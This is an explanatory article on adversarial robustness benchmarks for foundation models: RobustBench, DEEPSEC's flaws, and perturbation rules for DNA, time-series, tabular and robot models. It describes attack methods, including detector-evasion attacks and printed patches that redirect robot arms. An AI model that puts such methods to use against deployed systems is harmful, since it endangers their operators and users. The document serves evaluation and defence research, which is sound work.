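# Benchmarking the adversarial robustness of domain-specific foundation models

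## What a robustness benchmark measures that a performance leaderboard does not

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) treats this generality as the defining feature and lists law, medicine, finance and science among the fields that now use such models. Developers train domain-specific foundation models in the same way, but on one kind of specialised data, such as DNA sequences, medical scans, time series, tables or recordings of robots at work. During pretraining, the model learns from a large unlabelled dataset, often by predicting hidden pieces of the data, such as letters in a stretch of DNA. Someone then fine-tunes the model for a particular task by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset, such as DNA sequences labelled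 by whether they switch on a gene.

Researchers usually compare domain-specific foundation models on a performance leaderboard, which ranks them by average score on a fixed set of test inputs. A robustness benchmark ranks them by how well they perform when someone alters the inputs to make them fail. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong output.

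Spam filters were an early example of the problem. A simple filter might give every word a weight, add up the weights and block any message that scores above 3. A message containing "prize" (2.5) and "claim" (1.5) scores 4.0, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" (−0.8) and "agenda" (−0.6) at the bottom, the score drops to 2.6 and the message goes through, although readers still see the same advertisement. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces demonstrations against linear spam filters like this one to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that they could build such inputs efficiently for neural networks by following the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input.

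### What the attacker may do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, may change and knows. NIST classifies attacks by similar criteria. Researchers need these rules to judge whether an attack has succeeded. For example, a spammer who may delete the whole advertisement can always get past a spam filter, but gains nothing by doing so.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do with a hosted service, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000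 queries to succeed. Evaluators still prefer white-box tests because they want to know how the model performs against the best-informed attacker. White-box access is also realistic for openly released models, since anyone who downloads one has its weights.

For images, the usual limit on the attacker is a perturbation budget, written ε. Most commonly, ε caps the largest change to any single pixel value, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. With ε = 8/255, each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8. Evaluators choose ε so that no change within the budget alters the image's correct label.

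Two scores follow from these rules. Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts for input x, y for the correct class, n for the number of test inputs and Δ for the set of allowed changes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it, counts an input only if the model gets it right under every allowed change:

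$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

Robust accuracy differs from clean accuracy only in the "min", which makes an input's score 0 if even one permitted change succeeds. Leaving the input alone is itself a permitted change, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. The main leaderboard of RobustBench, a benchmark for image classifiers, has 99 rows, including one for an ordinary model with no defence. That model's clean accuracy of 94.78% would place it third, but it comes last in robust accuracy, with 0.0%.

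### A score that falls when attacks improve

Clean accuracy can be computed by running the model once on each test input and counting the correct answers. Computing robust accuracy the same way would mean running the model on every permitted version of each input, and there are far too many. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. At ε = 8/255 each number can take up to 17 whole-number values, which makes about 10^3780 permitted versions of a single image. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

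Evaluators test robustness with attacks, which are procedures that start from a test input and search for a permitted change that makes the model err. If an attack finds such a change, the model is not robust on that input. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the search may have missed a change that exists. The measured score counts every failed attack as a success for the model, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

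The user guide to the RobustBench software, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a small example in which successive attacks lower the bound on robust accuracy for the same published model. The model classifies 46 of 50 images correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. A simple gradient attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%. A better attack fools the model on 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct, or 54%. A further attack on those 27 fools the model on one more, which lowers the score to 52%.

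On the full test set, under the benchmark's standard attack, the same model scores 59.53%. This is higher than 52%, even though the attack is stronger, because a score of this size measured on 50 images has a sampling error of about seven points either way. Every leaderboard has sampling error, and more test data reduces it. Using a weak attack adds another error, which always overstates the model's robustness and does not shrink with more test data.

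The error in a reported robustness score can be as large as the score itself. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) examined a defence that a leading security conference had accepted and found a bug in its original evaluation code. After he changed one line, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. A reader who had only the published number could not have told this defence from a strong one. NIST describes a history in the field of other defences that performed well against relatively weak attackers and then failed against more powerful ones.

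Certified methods prove, for some inputs, that no permitted change can alter the prediction, and the share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. One entry on RobustBench's leaderboard has a proven lower bound of 32.24% and an upper bound of 32.64% from attacks, so its true robust accuracy must lie within a gap of less than half a point. The model gives up clean accuracy in return, reaching 44.73%, roughly half of what its neighbours in the table achieve. For models that were not trained to be certified, the lower bounds are often far too pessimistic, which is why Croce and colleagues chose to report only upper bounds.

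The upper bound holds only if the attack keeps its changes within the stated limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* documents an attack whose code let changes grow to 160/255 when the stated limit was 8/255. This made the defence look weaker than it was; with changes inside the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. Whether an attack stayed within the limit is easy to check. The attack software in the RobustBench example prints the largest change it made, 0.03137, which anyone can compare with 8/255.

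### How DEEPSEC went wrong

DEEPSEC, an early attempt to compare defences on a large scale, shows how an evaluation can mislead when it treats robustness as one more average. Ling and colleagues presented it in 2019 as a software platform for testing defended image classifiers, and its project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that the results misrepresented both the attacks and the defences. When Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench, they singled out three of his complaints: DEEPSEC averaged over attacks, used threat models that did not match the defences, and allowed perturbations that were far too large.

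Averaging accuracy across attacks can rank a weaker defence above a stronger one. If defence A keeps 90% accuracy against two attacks and 0% against a third, while defence B keeps 45% against all three, A has the better mean, 60% to 45%. But an attacker picks the attack that works best, which leaves A with 0% accuracy and B with 45%. Carlini points out that DEEPSEC gave its top mark for "average security" on CIFAR-10 to a defence called NAT, although earlier work had already found NAT strictly less accurate under attack than a defence DEEPSEC ranked lower. DEEPSEC also averaged across types of attack budget, so its scores describe an attacker unlike any real one. Carlini explains that a score of 60% then means that an attacker who picks a budget type at random with fixed odds, then picks at random from the attacks available for that type, fails 60% of the time.

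Carlini (2019) opened a GitHub thread titled *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*, in which DEEPSEC's maintainer defended the use of averages. He argued that security in practice is relative, since people reasonably consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP although neither can withstand every attack. The argument has some merit, because real attackers often put in little effort. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers relied on cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. But an average over 16 published attacks doesn't estimate what real attackers do, because the weights depend only on which attacks the designers included in the software package. Carlini also replied in the thread that imperfect defences can be ranked without averaging. Under the same budget, one of the disputed models kept roughly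 45% accuracy and another 9%.

The mismatched threat models are a subtler fault. The inventors of a defence usually state which changes it should resist. For one defence in DEEPSEC, a form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples so that the model learns to resist them), the inventors claimed resistance only to ℓ∞ changes below 0.031 on CIFAR-10. DEEPSEC also tested it against other kinds of change and counted the failures against it. Such a test can be useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, and Carlini asks only that evaluators say when they are testing beyond the original claim. Robustness to one kind of change does not necessarily carry over to another. In the RobustBench user guide, Croce and colleagues run four models on 1,000 photographs under heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model gets 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones get 38.8%,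 22.0% and 31.1%, although such training does help on average across all types of image corruption.

DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.6 on a pixel scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Carlini observes that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into a solid grey square. A classifier with fixed behaviour gives that square one label, so under that budget it can be robust on at most one class. With ten classes of equal size, true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%, whatever the defence, and any higher score at that budget means the attack missed changes that would have worked. DEEPSEC's own figures also suggest a weak attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A competent attacker would have done at least as well with the larger budget, because it permits every change that the smaller one does.

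DEEPSEC also had faults of execution as well as design. It built its adversarial examples against undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones, so none of the attacks adapted to the defence being tested. Some of the attacks were also faulty. DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for one well-known method, but Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. When he ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, the results averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. That variation was large enough to make many of the comparisons in DEEPSEC's table uncertain, and the table had no error bars.

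### RobustBench's answer

RobustBench appeared in 2020 and corrected several problems in earlier evaluations, first by standardizing the threat models. Attackers have full white-box access, and all attacks in a given table have the same budget. For CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares). For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The maintainers list each model under the threat model it was trained for.

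Every model is evaluated with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks that needs no manual tuning. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break, so the final score reflects the worst result for each image. Croce and colleagues had to exclude some types of defence that are known to confuse AutoAttack, so that a single standard attack would be meaningful. They also run the evaluation themselves, independently of the submitters. Submitters must provide the trained weights, though an entry without them may stay for a time, marked as unverified.

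An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to attack each listed defence in whatever way suited it, but too few took part. Using AutoAttack as a standard attack guarantees that every entry has been tested against at least one strong attack, but a defence may resist AutoAttack but not other attacks. RobustBench has two safeguards against this.

AutoAttack automatically raises a warning when its black-box component lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2%. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so black-box attacks should add little once the white-box ones have run. If they do add something, the gradients are probably an unreliable guide for the attack, an effect called gradient masking. One model prompted this rule. Its inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and the black-box component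 accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues gave that component 30 random starts instead of the usual one, the score fell to 7.40%.

The other safeguard is a column for the best attack that anyone has found. If an outside researcher breaks more images than AutoAttack did, the lower score goes into the table, and the ranking follows it. As of April 2026, 16 of the 99 entries on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a best-known score below their AutoAttack score. For most of them the difference is under a tenth of a point, which speaks well for the standard attack. For four it exceeds two points:

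| Defence | AutoAttack score | Best-known score | Flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | no |
| MeanSparse, added to a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | no |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | yes |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | yes |

The flag identified two of the four. Without the extra column, the first MeanSparse model would rank first instead of second, and Stable Neural ODE would rank fifth instead of sixteenth. Stable Neural ODE adds a component to an existing robust model. The attack that lowered its score used adversarial examples made against that older model, whose own best-known score is 66.56%. AutoAttack alone had indicated a gain of nearly five points from the added component, but the best available evidence gives no sign that it made the model more robust. In RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100,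 a version of the task with a hundred classes, another MeanSparse model also lost first place when its score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

The leaderboard is now largely a historical record, since in April 2026 it had no entry dated later than 2024. The best model's robust accuracy was 66.56% in the 2021 version of the table and 73.71% in April 2026, when the leader's clean accuracy was 93.68%. After years of work by many groups, an attacker who may shift each colour value by up to 8 out of 255 can still defeat the best listed model on at least a quarter of these small photographs. The true share may be higher, because the model's score is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

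### The objection from detection

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that RobustBench's attacker is also unrealistic because the altered images are easy to spot. An operator who spots them will discard them, so the attack fails even though the classifier would have been fooled.

They test the claim with a simple detector. It applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, and hands the strengths of those patterns to an ordinary statistical classifier that has learned to tell altered images from clean ones. They then replace the usual attack success rate (ASR), here the share of all images on which the attack fools the model, with a success rate under detection:

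$$\text{ASRD} = \text{FNR} \times \text{ASR}$$

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of altered images that the detector misses. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fools their undefended model every time, so its ASR is 100%. The better of their two statistical classifiers, using only the images, misses none of the altered ones, so the ASRD is 0%. Two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, also fool the model every time, but the detector misses 53.33% and 42.67% of their images. AutoAttack, which sets the ranking on RobustBench, therefore looks like the least dangerous of the three. It is even easier to detect on larger images, while detection of the other two barely changes.

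A detector that rejects every image has an ASRD of zero, so the number means little without the false-alarm rate. We can calculate that rate from the other figures Lorenz and colleagues print if we assume that their test sets held equal numbers of clean and altered images. On that assumption, the detector with the perfect CIFAR-10 result also rejected about 8% of the clean photographs. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size, it rejected about a third of the clean ones and still missed 11% of those altered by AutoAttack. A version of the detector that looks inside the network does much better on the shrunken pictures, with almost no false alarms. The choice of target model also matters. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended model. Most models on RobustBench are trained in ways that force the attacker to make larger changes,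 and the experiments do not include these models.

More seriously, the attacker in these experiments does not know about the detector. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the detector, named this as an open question. A detector is a second model, and an attacker who knows of it will look for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented an attack that does this. While the classifier still gives the right answer, the attack moves the image in a direction that pushes the classifier towards an error, after subtracting the part of that direction that would affect the detector. Once the classifier errs, the attack changes the image to fool the detector while preserving the classifier's error. This attack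 evaded four published detectors that nobody had broken before.

Detection is thus another defence and needs the same scrutiny as any other. Designers can harden a detector: *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains one against an attacker that alters images to evade it, and adjusts the detector in response. But the gap between naive and informed attackers remains wide in related work. In *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026), which concerns the different task of recognising forged videos, the performance of a detector built to resist manipulation falls from 93.3% on clean videos to 66.01% against an attacker with full access to it.

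Part of the objection still holds. Lorenz and colleagues are right that the 8/255 budget is a convention, and that a result at one budget on thumbnail photographs may reveal little about a deployed system. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy. Where an operator can reject suspicious inputs, the fair test is to attack the classifier and detector together as one system and report how many legitimate inputs they reject.

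### The working parts

A robustness benchmark has six parts: the changes it allows, the attacks that search among them, the models under test, the defences added to those models, the scores, and the code that lets others rerun it. DEEPSEC had all six and still produced misleading results, because a fault in any one part affects the final table. Croce and colleagues expected their design to carry over from photographs to other domains, but said this would require experts in those domains. That expertise is needed from the first part, deciding which changes to allow. A pixel's value can change by 8/255 without altering what the picture shows, whereas a letter of DNA can only stay the same or become a different letter, and a single substitution is sometimes enough to cause a disease.

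## Which changes to an input the attacker may make

Small pixel changes suit photographs because the result is still a usable picture and anyone can see that a cat is still a cat. Specialised data often lacks one or both of these properties. In a loan database, the monthly repayment has to agree with the loan amount and the interest rate, so an attacker who changes only one of them creates a row that could not exist. Hardly anyone can tell by reading a stretch of DNA whether its meaning has changed. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of tampered training data, gives this as a reason developers of DNA models struggle to filter out corrupted sequences.

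A small ε is therefore not enough to make a fair rule. A set of allowed changes has to pass three tests:

- The true label survives. If a change alters the right answer, a model that changes its answer has made no mistake.
- The altered input could exist, so that the model might receive it in use.
- A real attacker could produce it with the access that the threat model grants.

In symbols, the allowed versions of an input x are

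$$\Delta(x) = \{\,x' \in \mathcal{X} : y^*(x') = y^*(x) \text{ and } x' \in A(x)\,\}$$

where 𝒳 is the set of inputs that can occur, y* gives the true label, and A(x) holds everything the attacker can turn x into. Robust accuracy takes the worst case over this set, so a badly chosen set distorts the score directly. If the set includes changes that alter the label, or inputs that nobody could ever submit, the model loses points for failures that don't matter and looks weaker than it is. If the set omits changes that a real attacker would try, the model looks stronger than it is.

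### DNA

Models that read DNA often treat short runs of bases, the letters of DNA, as single symbols called tokens. A limit of five tokens therefore lets an attacker change many more bases than a limit of five bases would. For example, if a sequence of 300 bases is cut into 50 non-overlapping tokens of six bases each, replacing five tokens changes between 5 and 30 bases, or up to 10% of the sequence. Replacements picked at random would change an average of about 22.5 bases, because a random base differs from the original three times in four.

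Counting tokens can also exaggerate a change. If the attacker deletes just the first base, every later token boundary moves by one position and nearly all 50 tokens change. Bases are the better unit because mutations happen to bases, while tokens exist only inside the model.

A small budget counted in bases also lets an evaluator measure robust accuracy exactly instead of finding only an upper bound. With one substitution allowed, the 300-base sequence has 300 × 3 = 900 altered versions, and the evaluator can run the model on all of them. Two substitutions give 403,650 versions, which is still manageable for a small test set. Replacing five tokens gives about 2 × 10^24, so the evaluator has to search with attacks instead.

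It is harder to tell whether an edit changes the correct label. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three bases, called codons, and each codon specifies one amino acid of the protein. In sickle-cell disease, a single base change turns the codon GAG into GTG in a gene for haemoglobin, which puts the amino acid valine where glutamic acid should be. A model's prediction can correctly change after this edit. Changing GAG to GAA instead would leave the protein the same, because both codons specify glutamic acid. About a quarter of all possible single-base changes in coding DNA are synonymous, meaning that they don't change the protein.

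*Securing the Language of Life* (2025) tests hidden watermarks in DNA written by a language model against three attacks, which swap codons for their synonyms, substitute individual bases, or insert or delete bases. Base substitutions, insertions and deletions damaged the watermark most, but they can also change the protein, and an attacker who wants a working protein gains little from a sequence that no longer makes it.

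Synonymous codons are the closest thing in genomics to a safe ε, but they exist only in the 1 to 2% of the human genome that codes for protein. Many tasks for DNA models concern other regions, such as promoters, which help switch genes on and have no codon table. Changing one base in a promoter may break the site where a protein binds, or may do nothing, and often only a laboratory experiment can show which. Even a synonymous change sometimes disrupts how a cell processes the gene. An evaluator who cannot check whether an edit changes the correct label can still report how often small edits flip the model's prediction, but should call the result sensitivity, because some of those flips may be correct.

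Whether anyone could make the change depends on the setting. A patient can't edit the genome that a hospital sequences, but someone with access to the stored file could edit the file. A customer who orders synthetic DNA chooses every base, and one who wants to get a dangerous gene past a screening model has a strong reason to keep the gene working. *Poisoning the Genome* examines attacks through public sequence databases, but these change a model's training data, not the inputs to a finished model.

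### SafeGenes and the space between letters

An attacker can get around the lack of in-between letters by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each letter in its first step. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so the standard attacks for images work on them. Zhan and Moore (2025) took this approach in *SafeGenes*.

They call their targets genomic foundation models, but the models they tested, from the ESM family, read proteins as sequences of amino acids. The task is to judge whether a rare variant that swaps one amino acid causes disease or is benign. The variants come from genes linked to cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and to arrhythmia. For each sequence s the model adds up how plausible it finds every amino acid in its place, which gives a pseudo-log-likelihood, PLL(s). The score for a variant is the gap between the normal and the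 altered protein:

$$\lambda = |\mathrm{PLL}(s^{\text{normal}}) - \mathrm{PLL}(s^{\text{variant}})|$$

A large gap suggests that the variant causes disease. Preserving labels is difficult in this task because swapping one amino acid can make a healthy protein harmful.

The simpler of the two attacks, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every number in the embeddings up or down by 0.01, whichever increases the model's error. Zhan and Moore measure the damage by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The attack lowered the AUC on arrhythmia variants from 0.80 to 0.78. For cardiomyopathy variants, Zhan and Moore report a fall from 0.78 to 0.73 in one comparison and from 0.80 to 0.62 in another. They do not reconcile the two, so the main effect could be a drop of 0.05 or 0.18.

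The other attack places ten trainable embeddings, known as a soft prompt, in front of both sequences and adjusts them until benign variants look harmful. Here Zhan and Moore also report AUPR, which summarises how many of the variants flagged as harmful really are, across all thresholds. It fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for cardiomyopathy and from 0.83 to 0.79 for arrhythmia. AUC fell by up to 10 points, with the largest drop among the smaller models. But Zhan and Moore describe the method inconsistently. In one passage the attack updates the model's weights along with the prompt, and in another it updates only the prompt. If the weights changed, some of the damage came from retraining the model rather than from altering its input.

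None of these perturbations corresponds to a real sequence. The lookup table has one entry for each of the 20 standard amino acids, plus some special symbols, and shifting an entry by 0.01 produces values that match no other entry. A shift that small could only reach another amino acid if the two entries agreed to within 0.01 in every one of several hundred numbers, which is very unlikely in a trained model. The soft prompt does not represent amino acids at all. Both attacks require changing numbers inside the running model, and an attacker who could do that could also change the model's output directly.

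Embedding attacks can provide evidence about real inputs if the allowed region is large enough. If the region around a protein's embeddings contained every real substitution under study, a model that withstood all attacks in that region would also withstand those substitutions. At ε = 0.01, the region almost certainly contains no real protein except the original, so neither a successful nor a failed attack there shows how the model would handle actual variants. The experiments do show how steeply the score changes near real inputs, which a developer may want to know. *Biosecurity-Aware AI* (2025), a follow-up that builds an automated auditing agent, also attacks with soft prompts only in the embedding space, so its results have the same limit.

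### Time series

Forecasting models read a run of past values, such as hourly electricity use, and predict the next ones. These values are ordinary numbers, so small changes are at least possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, argue that a single limit is still too crude, because an attacker might alter a few readings heavily or many readings slightly. They limit both. For an input of L time steps, the allowed perturbations δ are

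$$\mathcal{S} = \{\,\delta \in \mathbb{R}^L : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The first condition limits the altered steps to a share r of the input, and the second limits the change to any one step to ε. With the standard input of 128 steps and r = 0.25, the attacker may alter up to 32 readings. By default these are the most recent ones, to which the models were most sensitive. This default also fits a plausible attacker who has recently gained access to the link between a meter and the forecaster and cannot rewrite the stored history.

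To treat large and small series alike, Zhang and colleagues multiply the limit by the variance of the input, ε* = ε · var(x). This creates a problem with units. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a series in kilowatts has a variance in squared kilowatts, and the size of the budget depends on the unit in which someone recorded the data. Suppose a building's power use has a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts, and set ε = 0.5:

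| Unit of the data | Standard deviation | Variance | Largest allowed change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Kilowatts | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Megawatts | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

Every row describes the same building, but the attacker can make any change when the data are in watts and almost none when they are in megawatts. The problem disappears if the evaluator first standardises each series by dividing it by its standard deviation, so that the variance is 1. The formula does not include this step, and the study's diagram of its method shows perturbations applied to raw inputs. Multiplying ε by the standard deviation would have made the step unnecessary. If the inputs were raw, comparisons between models on one dataset still hold, because every model was tested with the same budget, but comparisons between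 datasets do not.

The study tests six models on eight datasets, which include traffic, solar power, weather, sales and births. Four of the models allow gradient attacks. Of these, TimesFM, one of the most accurate models on clean data, was the worst affected, and its forecast error on the solar data rose to roughly 50 times its clean level. For the other three, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai, the average error on any dataset was at most about 2.6 times the clean level, according to the study's relative error deviation score. The remaining two models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort values into discrete bins, which blocks standard gradient attacks, so the study tested them only with black-box attacks. TimesFM also did worst under the black-box attack used on all six models, while the error of UniTS rose by at most 23%.

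Attackers could also steer some forecasts towards a chosen target, such as a flipped or steadily drifting version of the original, and were more successful at changing the whole forecast than one segment of it. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the input from 128 to 512 steps, the error under a gradient attack grew more than sevenfold. They conclude that longer inputs amplify attacks, but they held the share of altered steps at one half, so the number of altered readings also rose from 64 to 256. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a longer history from that of a bigger attack.

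They describe the perturbations as subtle, but the reported averages include budgets that allow large changes. At the top setting, r = 1 and ε = 1, an attacker may move every reading in standardised data by up to a full standard deviation. For a daily cycle shaped like a sine wave, that is 71% of the distance from the average to the peak. The attacker could set half of all readings exactly to the average and shrink the peaks to 29% of their height. A nearly flat line would be the right forecast from this altered record.

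In forecasting, falsifying a meter's record doesn't alter tomorrow's real demand, so in one sense every change preserves the true label. But forecasts depend on the record, so a convincing false trend should change them. Changes no larger than the meter's ordinary measurement error make a fairer test, because two unaltered records of the same day could differ by that much.

### Tables

A row in a table has to be consistent with itself, a condition that images lack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, built a benchmark around this. They looked for public datasets of real cases whose features, the columns of the table, obey known rules, and found five that met their criteria:

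| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| LCLD | Score loan requests | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | Detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| URL | Detect phishing links | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WIDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

Some constraints are logical. A web address cannot be shorter than the hostname it contains, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. Other constraints reflect what an attacker controls. Loan applicants cannot change the 19 features in the credit data that the lender computes, and a botnet operator cannot reduce the number of connections already made. Attackers also start only from rows they would want to change, such as phishing links or rejected loan requests. The idea of a motivated attacker fits the medical dataset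 less well, since it is hard to say who would falsify an intensive-care patient's measurements to alter a survival prediction.

The benchmark's attack, called CAA, has two stages. It begins with a gradient attack that raises the model's loss and subtracts a penalty for every broken rule, a device that *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) set out in an early version of the method. For the hostname rule a natural penalty is max(0, hostname length − address length). A 30-character hostname in a 25-character address would cost 5, and any valid row would cost nothing. Each step of the attack is

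$$x^{t+1} = R\Big(\Pi\Big(x^t + \eta^t\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\Big[\mathcal{L}(x^t, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x^t, \omega_i)\Big]\Big)\Big)$$

Here 𝓛 is the model's loss, ω_i is the i-th rule and η is the step size, which the attack adjusts as it runs. Π brings the row back within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the original, and R corrects any rule violations. If ten such steps fail, CAA switches to a slower genetic search. The search keeps a population of altered rows, generates 100 new ones in each of 100 rounds, and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules.

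A row that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack, because the evaluator assumes a monitoring system would reject it. An attack that ignores the rules can therefore produce invalid rows that make a model look more robust than it is. Counting those rows as successes would make the model look too weak. Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between scores against constrained and unconstrained attacks for models with ordinary training, so a model's score against an unconstrained attack is a poor guide to how it will do against a constrained one.

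Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness. On the credit data, five neural networks with ordinary training, none of them foundation models, had clean accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5% but robust accuracies between 0.0% and 53.6%. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same attack on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which read up to 10,000 labelled rows as context and classify new rows without further training. The attacker could see the context but change only the new rows. On the credit data, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the best specialised model.

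On the malware data, by contrast, the attack barely affected any of the five networks, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. They also call this dataset the most challenging to attack, because each constraint involves most of its 24,222 features. The networks may be robust, or the search may have been too weak to handle such complex constraints.

The benchmark relies on the distance limit to ensure that an altered row's label stays correct, because the constraints check only whether the row could exist and, partly, whether an attacker could make it. If features run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 lets an attacker move one feature across half its range, or four features by a quarter each. The altered row looks the same whether an applicant's income really rose that much or the applicant lied about it. In the first case the applicant might well repay the loan, and approving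 the request would be correct, but in the second the applicant would be as risky as before. Simonetto and colleagues chose ℓ2 because it is well established, and note that nobody had checked the more specialised distance measures against human judgement.

### Robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. An attacker could add faint noise to every pixel, but only with control of the camera feed. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) consider such noise impractical in the physical world and instead use a patch, a small square of arbitrary colours that someone could print as a sticker. The budget then limits the patch's area but not how much each pixel inside it can change. Their patch measures 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 5% of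 the view.

In the threat model of *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker may place one patch where the robot can see it, but may not alter the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction.

A patch in an image file is still a digital change, and it may not match any physical object. Many robots have one fixed camera and another on the wrist. When testing such robots, Xu and colleagues put a separate patch into each camera's image because they could not compute in real time how one patch would look from both. A single physical sticker could not produce that pair of images. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead place one virtual square, 25 centimetres wide, in a simulated scene. They compute how it looks from each camera and use depth information to hide any parts behind other objects.

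Printing a patch weakens the attack further, because ink, lighting and viewing angle change the colours that reach the camera. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that a patch designed to allow for changes in colour and angle redirected a real robot arm to the wrong object in 8 of 15 trials. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) notes that the smoothing of a real robot's movements can partly make up for the model's bad decisions, which also helps the defender.

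A change to a robot's input preserves the label if the task remains possible. Any robot told to pick up a cup would fail if a sticker covered the cup, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes hide important objects. A patch of random noise in the same position is a useful control. In one set of their simulated tasks, random patches raised the failure rate of the model OpenVLA from 14.1% to 34.8%, so an evaluator who compared the attack only with clean images would blame the attack for failures that a random patch also causes.

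### Worst cases and realistic faults

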